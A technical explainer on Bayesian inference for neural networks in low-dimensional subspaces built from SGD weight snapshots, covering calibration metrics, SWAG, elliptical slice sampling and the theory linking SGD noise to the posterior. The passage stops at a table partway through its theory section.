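# Bayesian inference for neural networks in subspaces built from SGD iterates

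## What the method tries to do and how calibration is measured

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. A modern image classifier has millions of weights. Training normally produces one setting of the weights, which is used for every later prediction, even though many other settings would fit the examples about as well and give different predictions on new inputs. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every setting and uses those probabilities to average the predictions, so confidence is lower where plausible networks disagree. The exact calculation is infeasible for a large network. Subspace inference from SGD iterates approximates it with less computation. The method records the weights at intervals during training, finds the few directions in which they moved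 most, and does the Bayesian calculation only along those directions.

### The posterior, and why it is hard to sample

Write w for the weights and D for the training data. A prior p(w) states how plausible each setting is before any data arrive; most work uses a broad Gaussian around zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to the labels in the data. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data and the prior:

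$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

To predict the label y of a new input x, Bayesian model averaging weights each network's prediction by its posterior probability. In practice one draws J weight vectors from the posterior and takes a plain mean:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} p(y \mid x, w_j)$$

If three draws of the weights give probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 that a photograph shows a cat, the averaged prediction is 0.78. Uncertainty that comes from not knowing the weights is called epistemic uncertainty, and more training data would normally shrink it. Individual networks can be very overconfident even when their average is sensible. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, saw this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.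 For some test images, successive draws swung between giving the true label a probability near 1 and a probability near 0.

Drawing from the posterior is hard. The denominator p(D) is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, and nobody can compute it for a large network. Sampling methods don't need p(D), because they only compare the posterior density at one point with the density at another. But they still have to explore a space of millions of dimensions, where the region of high probability has a complicated shape rather than a single bump. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran this kind of sampling at full scale to see what the posterior looks like. They used a 20-layer network, 40,960 training images and 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each draw took 70,248 steps, and each step needed a gradient over the whole training set. The total computation was equivalent to more than 60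 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training, which needs perhaps a few hundred.

Sampling has become much faster since 2019. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, collect results for sampled networks of up to 73 million weights, and for a language model in which the sampler covered 218 million of the 8 billion weights. They report that, from a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as the initial training. By their comparison, prediction can still take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when spread over ten processor cores, because each stored draw needs its own run of the network. The case for approximations that need less computation is therefore weaker than it was in 2019, but there still is one.

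### Reusing what training throws away

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to train. It picks a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient g of the loss on that batch, and moves the weights a little way downhill, with a step size η called the learning rate:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

An iterate, or snapshot, is the full weight vector at one training step. Because each batch is random, the gradient is noisy, and so are the weight updates. If the learning rate η stays high, the weights keep moving around a region of good solutions instead of converging. Ordinary training keeps the last iterate and discards the rest.

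Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, proposed keeping the SGD iterates. Their method, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to the iterates and treats it as an approximate posterior, assuming that their spread gives information about the posterior's shape. Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, used the iterates only to choose directions, then ran a separate inference method over the coordinates along those directions. Five directions were enough for a notable gain on a network with 36 million weights.

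### What the method has to compete with

The simplest baseline is a single trained network. Training with the usual penalty on large weights approximately finds the peak of the posterior, and the network predicts using only the weights found there, without accounting for the rest of the posterior around them.

Temperature scaling repairs the outputs of such a network and leaves the weights alone. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, took the raw class scores of a trained classifier, divided them all by one number τ, and chose τ on held-out data. A τ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together without changing which class comes first, so accuracy stays exactly where it was. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this one number cut the calibration error of a 110-layer convolutional network from 16.53% to 1.26%. That is a demanding baseline for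 anything more expensive. (τ has nothing to do with the posterior temperature T, which divides the log-likelihood of the weights and so changes the posterior itself.)

Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, and for some years people took this to be a general rule. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the newest image classifiers at the time, notably those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. The early tests of methods based on SGD iterates used convolutional networks, so part of the overconfidence these methods corrected may be specific to that generation of models.

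The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on the trained weights. It expands the loss to second order around those weights, where the slope is zero, and uses the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives as the covariance (*Laplace Redux*, 2021). The Gaussian therefore has less variance in directions where the loss curves more sharply. With d weights, the matrix of second derivatives has d² entries, so for large networks people keep only its diagonal or some blocks. The method needs no retraining, but *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes severe underfitting as a known defect, meaning that networks drawn from the Gaussian can fit even the training data poorly.

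The 60 million epochs come from running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is the negative log of the posterior. It gives the particle a random push, follows it for many small steps and records where it ends up. If it runs for long enough, it produces draws from the true posterior. Researchers use HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less compute, and rarely deploy it.

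A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts. It is simple, hard to outperform, and the standard comparison for uncertainty estimates, although Sommer and Rügamer note that it is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were a little low. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

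Expected calibration error (ECE) turns such a table into one number. One sorts the n test predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the top class, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin B weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. It gets 48 of the 60 right, an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.10, and 26 of the 40 right, an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of 0.05. With each group in its own bin, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. If the two bins are merged, mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE drops to 0.04. No prediction has changed, but underconfidence in the second group now offsets part of the overconfidence in the first.

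*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) lists this sensitivity to bins among several problems with ECE. ECE is a biased estimate of the true calibration error, and the bias can differ between models, which is a problem when ranking them. It also uses only the predicted probability of the top class. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that scores perfectly even though it ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequency of the label.

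Two other scores measure the quality of the whole prediction. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the true label. A p of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a p of 0.01 gives 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. The Brier score is the squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and it penalizes such mistakes less heavily. Some papers divide it by the number of classes and some don't, so raw values are not always comparable between papers.

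When the output is a number, the usual check is interval coverage, the share of test outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated level. If a model issues 95% intervals for the prices of 200 houses and 172 prices fall inside, coverage is 86% and the intervals are too narrow. Coverage should be reported with interval width, because wide enough intervals cover everything. In one small regression task, *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) measured 86% coverage both for HMC and for a noisier variant that needs less computation, but the variant's intervals were 46% wider (2.62 against 1.79). Average coverage can also hide errors that cancel. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) reports that intervals from deep ensembles were strongly overconfident in some places and strongly underconfident in others.

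### A better NLL without better calibration

Papers in this field often draw conclusions about calibration from NLL, but these conclusions can be wrong. Two hypothetical classifiers for a balanced two-class problem illustrate this. Each gives its top class the same confidence on every input.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
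| Classifier B | 90% | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

B has a clearly lower NLL and Brier score than A, but it is worse calibrated. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a standard decomposition of expected NLL into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the uncertainty about the label that would remain after perfectly correcting the stated probabilities. A has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement error of 0.50, while B has 0.05 and 0.33. B's better separation of the classes lowers its NLL by more than its overconfidence raises it.

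Ashukha and colleagues found that log-likelihood also tracks accuracy in real networks, with a correlation above 0.86 across the models they tested. Averaging several networks tends to raise accuracy, so we should expect it to improve NLL whether or not it improves calibration. To address this, Ashukha and colleagues compare methods only after temperature scaling each one. This made the differences between Bayesian methods (including SWAG) and conventional networks much smaller, and on several architectures the conventional networks mostly caught up with the Laplace approximation and two other Bayesian methods. NLL can also get worse while accuracy improves. During one stretch of training, Guo and colleagues saw a network's test error fall from 29% to 27% as its test NLL rose.

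### Close to the posterior, or calibrated?

An approximate posterior can be faithful, meaning that it gives nearly the same predictions as the exact posterior, and it can be calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Calibration can be measured without knowing the exact posterior. If the weights really came from the prior and the labels from the likelihood, the exact posterior's 95% intervals would contain the truth 95% of the time on average, so a faithful approximation would also be well calibrated. But people choose priors over network weights largely for convenience, and don't believe that the data were actually generated this way.

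It is easy to get good calibration without approximating the posterior faithfully. A single temperature-scaled network can be very well calibrated, even though it has no distribution over weights. In a more instructive example, Yao and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on points from a cubic curve, leaving a gap in the middle with no data, and compared HMC with a fast approximation called probabilistic backpropagation. The mean predictions were identical. In the gap, HMC's uncertainty widened, as the posterior for that model and prior requires, while the approximation's stayed far too narrow. Yet the approximation had the better test NLL, 0.25 against 0.42, because the true curve in the gap happened to lie where the narrow prediction put it. Ranking the two methods by test NLL would therefore have favored the one that approximated the posterior less well.

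The same split appears on CIFAR-10. In the HMC experiments of Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, the best-calibrated methods were deep ensembles and mean-field variational inference, which fits a Gaussian that treats every weight as independent. But mean-field inference was also the furthest from HMC of the approximate Bayesian methods they tried. HMC was somewhat underconfident, and two samplers that add noise to SGD, which followed its calibration curve more closely, were underconfident too.

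That last result is a mild case of faithfulness without calibration, and worse ones may exist. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) restricted the inner weights of a small network to a finite list of candidates, which let them write down the predictive distribution exactly. When they chose candidates that fit the data as well as possible, the predictions did not become more certain as the network and the dataset grew in proportion. They conclude that the full Bayesian predictive distribution may be poorly calibrated. They did not measure calibration on real data, so this conclusion is tentative.

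A low ECE is therefore no evidence that SGD iterates approximate the posterior, and their predictions can still be useful even if they match HMC poorly. Test scores can serve as a proxy for faithfulness to the posterior only where the exact posterior is known to predict well. Yao and colleagues designed a second regression task to meet this condition, and HMC had the lowest error and nearly the best likelihood on it. The scores still misordered some of the other methods. One variational method, for example, had a better test likelihood than a deep ensemble despite having about twice the prediction error.

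## How stored iterates become a posterior over a few coordinates

In subspace inference, the unknowns are the distances moved along perhaps five or ten directions in weight space, and the weights stay fixed along every other direction. The 2019 paper by Izmailov and colleagues separates constructing the subspace from doing inference inside it, so one can change the sampler without changing the rest of the procedure.

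### Collecting the snapshots

The procedure starts from a network that ordinary training has already brought to a good solution. SGD then continues at a constant learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving. In the example commands that Izmailov and colleagues published with their code, the convolutional network VGG-16 trains on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs. The learning rate begins at 0.05, and from epoch 161 onward SGD runs at a constant 0.01 while the program collects snapshots of the weights. This rate is a fifth of the initial one but well above the rates at which training schedules usually end.

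At the end of each epoch, the program saves a snapshot of the weights, w_i, and updates a running mean of the snapshots. Saving once per epoch is a convention, and the spacing c can be changed. The final mean is the stochastic weight averaging (SWA) solution, w_SWA, which becomes the center of the subspace. Maddox and colleagues repeat the usual argument for using the mean, which is that SGD tends to finish near the boundary of the region of good solutions, while the average lies further inside.

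The program also stores the deviations a_i = w_i − w_SWA for the last M snapshots. Memory limits M, which Izmailov and colleagues set to 20. In the VGG-16 run, about 140 snapshots contribute to the center, but only the last 20 determine the directions.

### From snapshots to directions

Put the M deviations side by side as the columns of a matrix A, which has d rows, one per weight. A singular value decomposition factors this matrix into three others:

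$$A = U S V^{\top}$$

The columns u₁, u₂, … of U are perpendicular unit vectors in weight space. S holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and s_k² is the sum of the squared deviations along u_k, so the snapshots spread out most along u₁. The method does not use V, which describes how to rebuild each snapshot from these directions.

The projection basis P consists of the first K directions, each multiplied by its singular value. Every point in the subspace is then

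$$w = w_{\mathrm{SWA}} + Pz, \qquad P = [\,s_1u_1,\;\dots,\;s_Ku_K\,]$$

where z is a list of K coordinates. Setting z to zero gives the SWA network. Because of the scaling, one unit of any coordinate covers a distance in proportion to how far SGD moved in that direction, so a single prior width can serve all K coordinates.

That prior is a Gaussian centered on zero, N(0, σ²I). In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Izmailov and colleagues set σ = 1 so that the prior would roughly match the distribution of the SGD iterates. An exact match requires dividing the singular values by √(M − 1), because they grow with the number of snapshots. Omitting this division has the same effect as widening the prior. The full paper requires only that the columns of P be proportional to the singular values and does not specify σ. The VGG-16 command sets σ to 2.

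### A network with three weights

Suppose a network has three weights and SGD produces four snapshots: (4, 2, 1), (−2, 2, 1), (4, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 1). Their mean is (1, 1, 1), and the deviations from it are (3, 1, 0), (−3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0) and (−3, −1, 0). As columns of A they give

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 & 3 & -3\\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AA^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 36 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 4 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

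The singular values are the square roots of the diagonal entries, 6 and 2. The first direction is simply the axis of the first weight, and it carries 36/40 = 90% of the variance. Dividing the singular values by √3 gives 3.46 and 1.15, the sample standard deviations of the first two weights. With K = 2 the subspace is

$$w = (1 + 3.46\,z_1,\;\; 1 + 1.15\,z_2,\;\; 1)$$

The third weight never moved during training, so no choice of z can change it. Every network drawn from the posterior has a 1 there, and the weight's posterior standard deviation is exactly zero, even if the training data leave its value completely undetermined. With K = 1, the second weight is also fixed, although it did move during training.

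In a real network, nearly every weight moves at least a little between snapshots, so the method holds combinations of weights fixed but few individual weights. Twenty snapshots span at most 20 directions, so in a network with 36 million weights, the method has no uncertainty in nearly 36 million directions.

The published algorithm departs from this calculation in two ways. First, it subtracts the running mean at the time of each snapshot, since the final mean isn't available yet. In the toy example, with a running mean that starts at the first snapshot, this shrinks the total squared deviation from 40 to 24.8 and turns the leading direction by about one degree. After 120 earlier snapshots, a new one hardly moves the mean, so the effect mostly disappears. Second, and this may matter more in practice, it decomposes deviations from the long-run mean rather than from the mean of the last 20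 snapshots. If the weights are still drifting slowly, those 20 all lie to one side of the long-run mean, and the leading direction is partly the direction of the drift.

### A different model, with its own prior

To find the likelihood of a given z, one builds the full weight vector, runs the network over the training data and adds up the log-probabilities of the labels:

$$p(D \mid z) = p(D \mid w = w_{\mathrm{SWA}} + Pz), \qquad p(z \mid D) \propto p(D \mid z)\,p(z)$$

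(In practice Izmailov and colleagues also divide the log-likelihood by a temperature T, because a posterior over so few coordinates otherwise comes out too narrow.)

Izmailov and colleagues treat the network with coordinates z as a separate model that shares many properties with the original, because its posterior is not the original posterior in new coordinates. A change of coordinates needs an invertible map, with a determinant that converts volumes between the two coordinate systems. P has millions of rows and a handful of columns, so it has no determinant, and almost every setting of the weights corresponds to no z. They illustrate the problem with a round Gaussian in two dimensions, restricted to the line x − y = c. The line has no area, so the Gaussian gives it a probability of zero, just as the full posterior gives the whole subspace a probability of zero.

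A perfect sampler in z would recover the exact posterior of the small model, but this wouldn't show how close that posterior is to the one over all the weights. The usual checks on a sampler, such as comparing several runs, can't reveal an error caused by the missing directions. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Faller and Martin, 2026) instead judges a subspace by how well it approximates the Laplace approximation over all the weights, and proposes a measure for comparing subspaces when that full approximation is unknown.

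The prior is also unusual because the center, directions and scale come from running SGD on the training data, and the likelihood then uses the same data again. The prior mainly keeps z in a region where the networks work well. Izmailov and colleagues argue that its exact form matters little as long as it is broad.

The smaller model is far easier to sample. Izmailov and colleagues cite a standard scaling result for HMC that the work per independent draw grows as the 5/4 power of the number of dimensions. Going from 36 million dimensions to five would cut the work by a factor of several hundred million, if nothing else about the problem changed. The small model should also have fewer redundancies. In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged, so the full posterior contains long ridges of equivalent networks. A five-dimensional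 plane will mostly cut across these ridges.

### Sampling the coordinates

Izmailov and colleagues tried four inference methods in the subspace. Two are samplers, and two fit a distribution that is easy to draw from.

Elliptical slice sampling suits the problem because the prior on z is Gaussian. Murray, Adams and MacKay (2010), in *Elliptical slice sampling*, designed it for such priors. From the current point z, with likelihood L(z), one update goes as follows:

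1. Draw a second point ν from the prior. Together z and ν define an ellipse, z cos θ + ν sin θ, which passes through z at θ = 0.
2. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, and set a threshold log L(z) + log u, which lies somewhat below the current log-likelihood.
3. Draw an angle θ from the full circle and compute the log-likelihood at that point of the ellipse.
4. If it exceeds the threshold, move there. If not, exclude the part of the circle beyond the failed angle, keeping the side that contains the current point, and draw a new angle from what is left.

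In the toy example, suppose K = 1 and the likelihood is Gaussian in the first weight, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Then log L(z) = −6z², up to a constant. The chain starts at z = 0.2, where the log-likelihood is −0.24. A draw of u = 0.5 sets the threshold at −0.93, and the draw from the prior is ν = 1.1. The first angle, 2.0 radians, gives z = 0.92 and a log-likelihood of −5.0, which is below the threshold, so the proposal is rejected. The second angle, −0.4, gives z = −0.24 and a log-likelihood of −0.36, which is above the threshold, so the proposal is accepted. The update moves the first weight from 1.69 to 0.15 and takes two likelihood evaluations.

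The test in step 4 checks only the likelihood, because moving around the ellipse already respects the prior. This holds because rotating two independent draws from the same Gaussian leaves their joint density unchanged. The update needs no gradients and has no step size to tune. It always accepts a point eventually, since the allowed range of angles shrinks toward the current point, which passes the test.

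Natarovskii, Rudolf and Sprungk (2021) proved in *Geometric Convergence of Elliptical Slice Sampling* that, under weak conditions, the chain converges geometrically to the posterior, meaning that the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The result is qualitative, so it can't be used to work out how many steps are enough. In their numerical experiments, the sampler performed about equally well in any number of dimensions, even in cases the proof does not cover.

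Subspace inference uses this sampler under quite different conditions from those in which Murray and colleagues tested it. Their problems had strong priors and fairly weak likelihoods, and drawing ν from a large correlated Gaussian could take most of the time. They accepted extra likelihood evaluations, perhaps doubling the running time, to avoid tuning. In a five-dimensional subspace, drawing ν means drawing five random numbers, and nearly all the time goes on the likelihood, which needs a pass over the whole training set. The likelihood is also very sharp, because tens of thousands of examples constrain only five coordinates, so more angles fail per update. Dividing the log-likelihood by a large temperature widens the posterior and also reduces the number of failed angles.

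The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) is a version of HMC that chooses its own step size and path length. It extends a simulated path until the path starts to double back, which saves the user from setting the length by trial and error. It still needs gradients, and *Multiproposal Elliptical Slice Sampling* (2026) gives this as the reason to consider the elliptical method when the prior is Gaussian. In the subspace the gradient follows from the chain rule:

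$$\nabla_z \log p(D \mid z) = P^{\top}\,\nabla_w \log p(D \mid w)$$

Although z has only K entries, each gradient requires backpropagation through the full network for every training example. In the workshop version, Izmailov and colleagues dropped NUTS after the first small experiment because elliptical slice sampling and variational inference scaled better.

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. The simple form is the mean-field one, an uncorrelated Gaussian q(z), which for K = 5 has ten numbers to fit. It adjusts them to maximize

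$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\bigl[\log p(D \mid z)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

The first term is larger when q favors values of z that fit the data. The second is a penalty that grows as q departs from the prior. This optimization can use small random batches of data, whereas the two samplers need the likelihood of the whole training set. That likelihood can be summed batch by batch, so memory is not an obstacle. The drawback is that q is assumed to be an uncorrelated Gaussian, which can't represent a posterior where the data constrain the sum of two coordinates tightly and their difference loosely.

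RealNVP relaxes the assumption. It passes Gaussian noise through a chain of invertible transformations. Each one leaves some coordinates unchanged and shifts and stretches the others by amounts that a small neural network computes. Because each step is invertible, the density of the result is easy to calculate, and the objective stays the same. In principle, the resulting distribution can have a very complicated shape.

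How much the choice of inference method matters depends on the shape of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared the methods on a small regression problem. In the subspace built from SGD snapshots, the posterior was close to Gaussian, and all the methods produced reasonable draws. In a subspace built to contain a curved path between two trained networks, elliptical slice sampling followed the curve, but neither variational method fit the posterior reasonably well. RealNVP's failure was more surprising because it is flexible, and they suggested that such shapes are hard for it to learn in practice. For the ordinary SGD subspace, the ten-number Gaussian may well be enough.

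### From draws of z to a prediction

Each draw z_j gives a complete network with weights w_SWA + Pz_j, and Bayesian model averaging over J such networks gives the prediction. In the regression experiments every network outputs a mean μ_j and a variance σ_j² for each input, and Izmailov and colleagues summarize the resulting mixture as a single Gaussian. Its mean μ̂ is the average of the μ_j, and its variance is

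$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \sigma_j^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (\mu_j - \hat\mu)^2$$

The first sum is the data noise that the networks predict, and the second is the spread of their mean predictions, which is the epistemic part. Suppose two draws predict means of 10 and 14, each with a standard deviation of 1. The combined mean is 12 and the variance is 1 + 4 = 5, so the 95% interval is 12 ± 4.4. Either network alone would give an interval of about ± 2 around its own mean.

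### SWAG uses the spread itself

SWAG starts from the same run of SGD but never evaluates a likelihood after training. Maddox and colleagues keep the running mean of the weights, a running mean of their squares, and a matrix D̂ with the last M deviations as columns, measured from the running mean. At the end of the run, these give two estimates of the iterates' covariance:

$$\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}} = \mathrm{diag}\bigl(\overline{w^2} - w_{\mathrm{SWA}}^2\bigr), \qquad \Sigma_{\mathrm{low}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\,\hat D \hat D^{\top}$$

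The diagonal estimate covers every weight and ignores correlations. The low-rank estimate includes correlations but has at most M directions. SWAG's approximate posterior is a Gaussian centered on w_SWA with covariance ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low). To draw from it, one generates two vectors of standard normal noise, ε₁ with d entries and ε₂ with M entries, and computes

$$\tilde w = w_{\mathrm{SWA}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}^{1/2}\,\varepsilon_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(M-1)}}\,\hat D\,\varepsilon_2$$

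The sum is halved because both estimates include each weight's variance, which would otherwise be counted twice. For the first toy weight, using deviations from the final mean, the diagonal estimate is 9 and the low-rank estimate is 12. They differ only because the first divides by four and the second by three. Half their sum is 10.5. Maddox and colleagues tried other factors on a large convolutional network and found that one half and one quarter worked best. Covariances between different weights appear only in the low-rank estimate, so halving the sum roughly preserves the variances but cuts every covariance in half.

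In tests by Maddox and colleagues, thirty draws were enough for stable accuracy, and about three already matched the NLL of the SWA network. Many convolutional networks have batch-normalization layers, which rescale signals using averages from training. Those averages are wrong for sampled weights, so Maddox and colleagues recomputed them for each draw by passing training images through the sampled network. The NLL was significantly worse when they skipped this step. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, they used a random 10% of the training images for each draw.

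SWAG therefore uses the iterates' spread without checking it, while subspace inference tests values of z against the likelihood. To see the difference in the toy example, suppose the data constrain the three weights separately, each around 1, with standard deviations of 1, 5 and 5. The prior on z is standard normal and matches the iterates' spread.

| Standard deviation of | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
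|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| SWAG | 3.24 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Subspace inference, K = 2 | 0.96 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Subspace inference, K = 1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

SGD moved the first weight much further than the data justify, and SWAG keeps that excess spread, which subspace inference removes. SGD moved the second weight too little, and the likelihood can't correct this because the prior has a standard deviation of 1.15 and the posterior can't be wider than the prior in this example. Doubling σ would raise the posterior standard deviation of the second weight to 2.10 and leave that of the first at 0.99. Subspace inference can thus correct a spread that is too wide more easily than one that is too narrow, and the claim that the prior hardly matters holds only when σ is large enough.

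The first kind of error occurred in a 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, where Izmailov and colleagues found that SWAG overestimated the variance along the leading direction. A Gaussian fitted in the subspace matched the posterior more closely. They had tempered the likelihood, which made the posterior much wider than the standard one, so SWAG's overestimate would have been larger relative to an untempered posterior.

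SWAG has an advantage outside the stored directions, though it may be small. Its diagonal part gives some variance to every weight that moved, whereas subspace inference gives none beyond its K directions. But Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance along random directions, since a random direction in a space of millions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to every direction SGD explored.

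### What it costs

Collecting the snapshots adds little to training time because the collection phase replaces the last part of the normal schedule. The main burden is storage. One copy of 36 million 32-bit weights takes 144 MB, so 20 snapshots take about 2.9 GB. The snapshots don't need to be on the GPU.

When M is much smaller than d, one can compute the decomposition from the M × M matrix of inner products between the deviations. This takes time proportional to M²d, which grows only linearly with the size of the network. Izmailov and colleagues report that an exact decomposition for their 36-million-weight network took 4 minutes on a laptop, while training the network took about eight hours on a GPU. A randomized version, which first multiplies A by a few random vectors to find the leading directions, is even faster when K is small.

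One can delete the snapshots afterwards. The five directions and the center take 0.86 GB, and each posterior draw adds five numbers. SWAG with 20 columns has to store 22 vectors the size of the network, which take about 3.2 GB.

Inference can take considerably more compute than the decomposition. If elliptical slice sampling needs eight likelihood evaluations per draw, 30 draws require 240 forward passes over the training set. A forward pass takes roughly a third as long as a training pass, so the total is equivalent to about 80 training epochs, more than a quarter of a 300-epoch run. Discarding early draws and compensating for correlation between successive draws would add to this. SWAG doesn't need this computation, and at prediction time the two methods require the same compute per draw.

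## Theory: how the spread of SGD iterates relates to the posterior

SWAG and subspace inference both use the spread of the SGD iterates to describe the posterior. SGD was designed to lower a loss, not to sample from a posterior, so using its iterates this way needs a justification. The argument behind both methods dates from 2017 and holds exactly only under conditions that deep networks don't meet.

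### When SGD samples from a posterior

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) studied how SGD with a constant learning rate moves around a minimum. After enough steps, the weights follow a stationary distribution, so the probability of finding them in any given region stays the same from step to step. They asked which SGD settings bring this distribution closest to the posterior.

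Their answer rests on four assumptions:

1. The noise in the batch gradient is Gaussian, with covariance C/b, where b is the batch size and C is the covariance of the gradients of single examples.
2. C is the same everywhere the iterates go, and it has full rank, so every direction receives some noise.
3. The learning rate η is small enough to treat the steps as continuous motion.
4. The loss in that region is a quadratic bowl that curves upward in every direction. Its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is H.

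SGD then behaves like a random walk on a spring, which physicists call an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Its stationary distribution is a Gaussian centered on the minimum, with a covariance Σ that solves

$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{b}\,C$$

With N training examples, the posterior in the same bowl is also Gaussian, with covariance H⁻¹/N. The two match if the noise is equally strong in all directions and η has the right value. For any other kind of noise, Mandt and colleagues derived the best compromise, the constant learning rate that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch) from the iterates' distribution to the posterior:

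$$\eta^* = \frac{2b}{N}\cdot\frac{d}{\mathrm{tr}(C)}$$

Here d is the number of weights and tr(C)/d is the average noise variance per weight. Getting the exact posterior requires replacing η with the matrix (2b/N)C⁻¹. This makes the steps smaller in noisier directions, so that step size times noise variance is the same in every direction. The matrix has d² entries, which makes it impractical for a large network, and neither SWAG nor subspace inference uses it. Momentum multiplies Σ by a constant, which is ten at the common momentum setting of 0.9, but does not change its shape.

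The theory works well for simple models. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, Mandt and colleagues measured a covariance that closely matched the predicted one.

### One direction at a time

The case of a single direction shows what goes wrong when the noise is uneven. Let x be the distance from the minimum along a direction with curvature λ. The batch gradient is λx plus a noise term ξ with variance s², so one step of SGD gives

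$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,x_t - \eta\,\xi_t$$

The new noise is independent of x_t, so the variances add. If V is the variance of x, one step turns it into (1 − ηλ)²V + η²s². In the stationary state this must equal V again, which gives

$$V = \frac{\eta^2 s^2}{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^2} = \frac{\eta s^2}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)}$$

The formula holds for ηλ between 0 and 2 and doesn't rely on a continuous-time approximation. Above 2 the steps overshoot, below 0 they push the weights away from the center, and in both cases the variance grows without limit. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) derives a more general version in which the curvature also varies between batches, which widens the spread further.

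If the gradient noise variance s² is the same in every direction, the variance V of the SGD iterates is close to ηs²/(2λ). The posterior variance is 1/(Nλ), so both are inversely proportional to the curvature λ, and the learning rate η only sets the overall scale of V.

In a neural network the noise is usually stronger where the curvature is higher. A direction is sharp because the outputs react strongly to movement along it, and for the same reason the gradients of single examples are large there and differ a lot. If the model's probabilities are correct and there are plenty of data, C and H are equal at the minimum. Then s² = λ/b, and the curvature cancels:

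$$V = \frac{\eta}{b\,(2-\eta\lambda)} \approx \frac{\eta}{2b}$$

The iterates now spread about equally in all directions, whether sharp or flat. The table gives variances in millionths for N = 50,000, b = 100 and η = 0.01, with s² = 0.01 in the case of equal noise.

| Curvature λ | Posterior | SGD, equal noise | SGD, noise proportional to λ | Averages over one epoch, noise proportional to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
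| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 49 |

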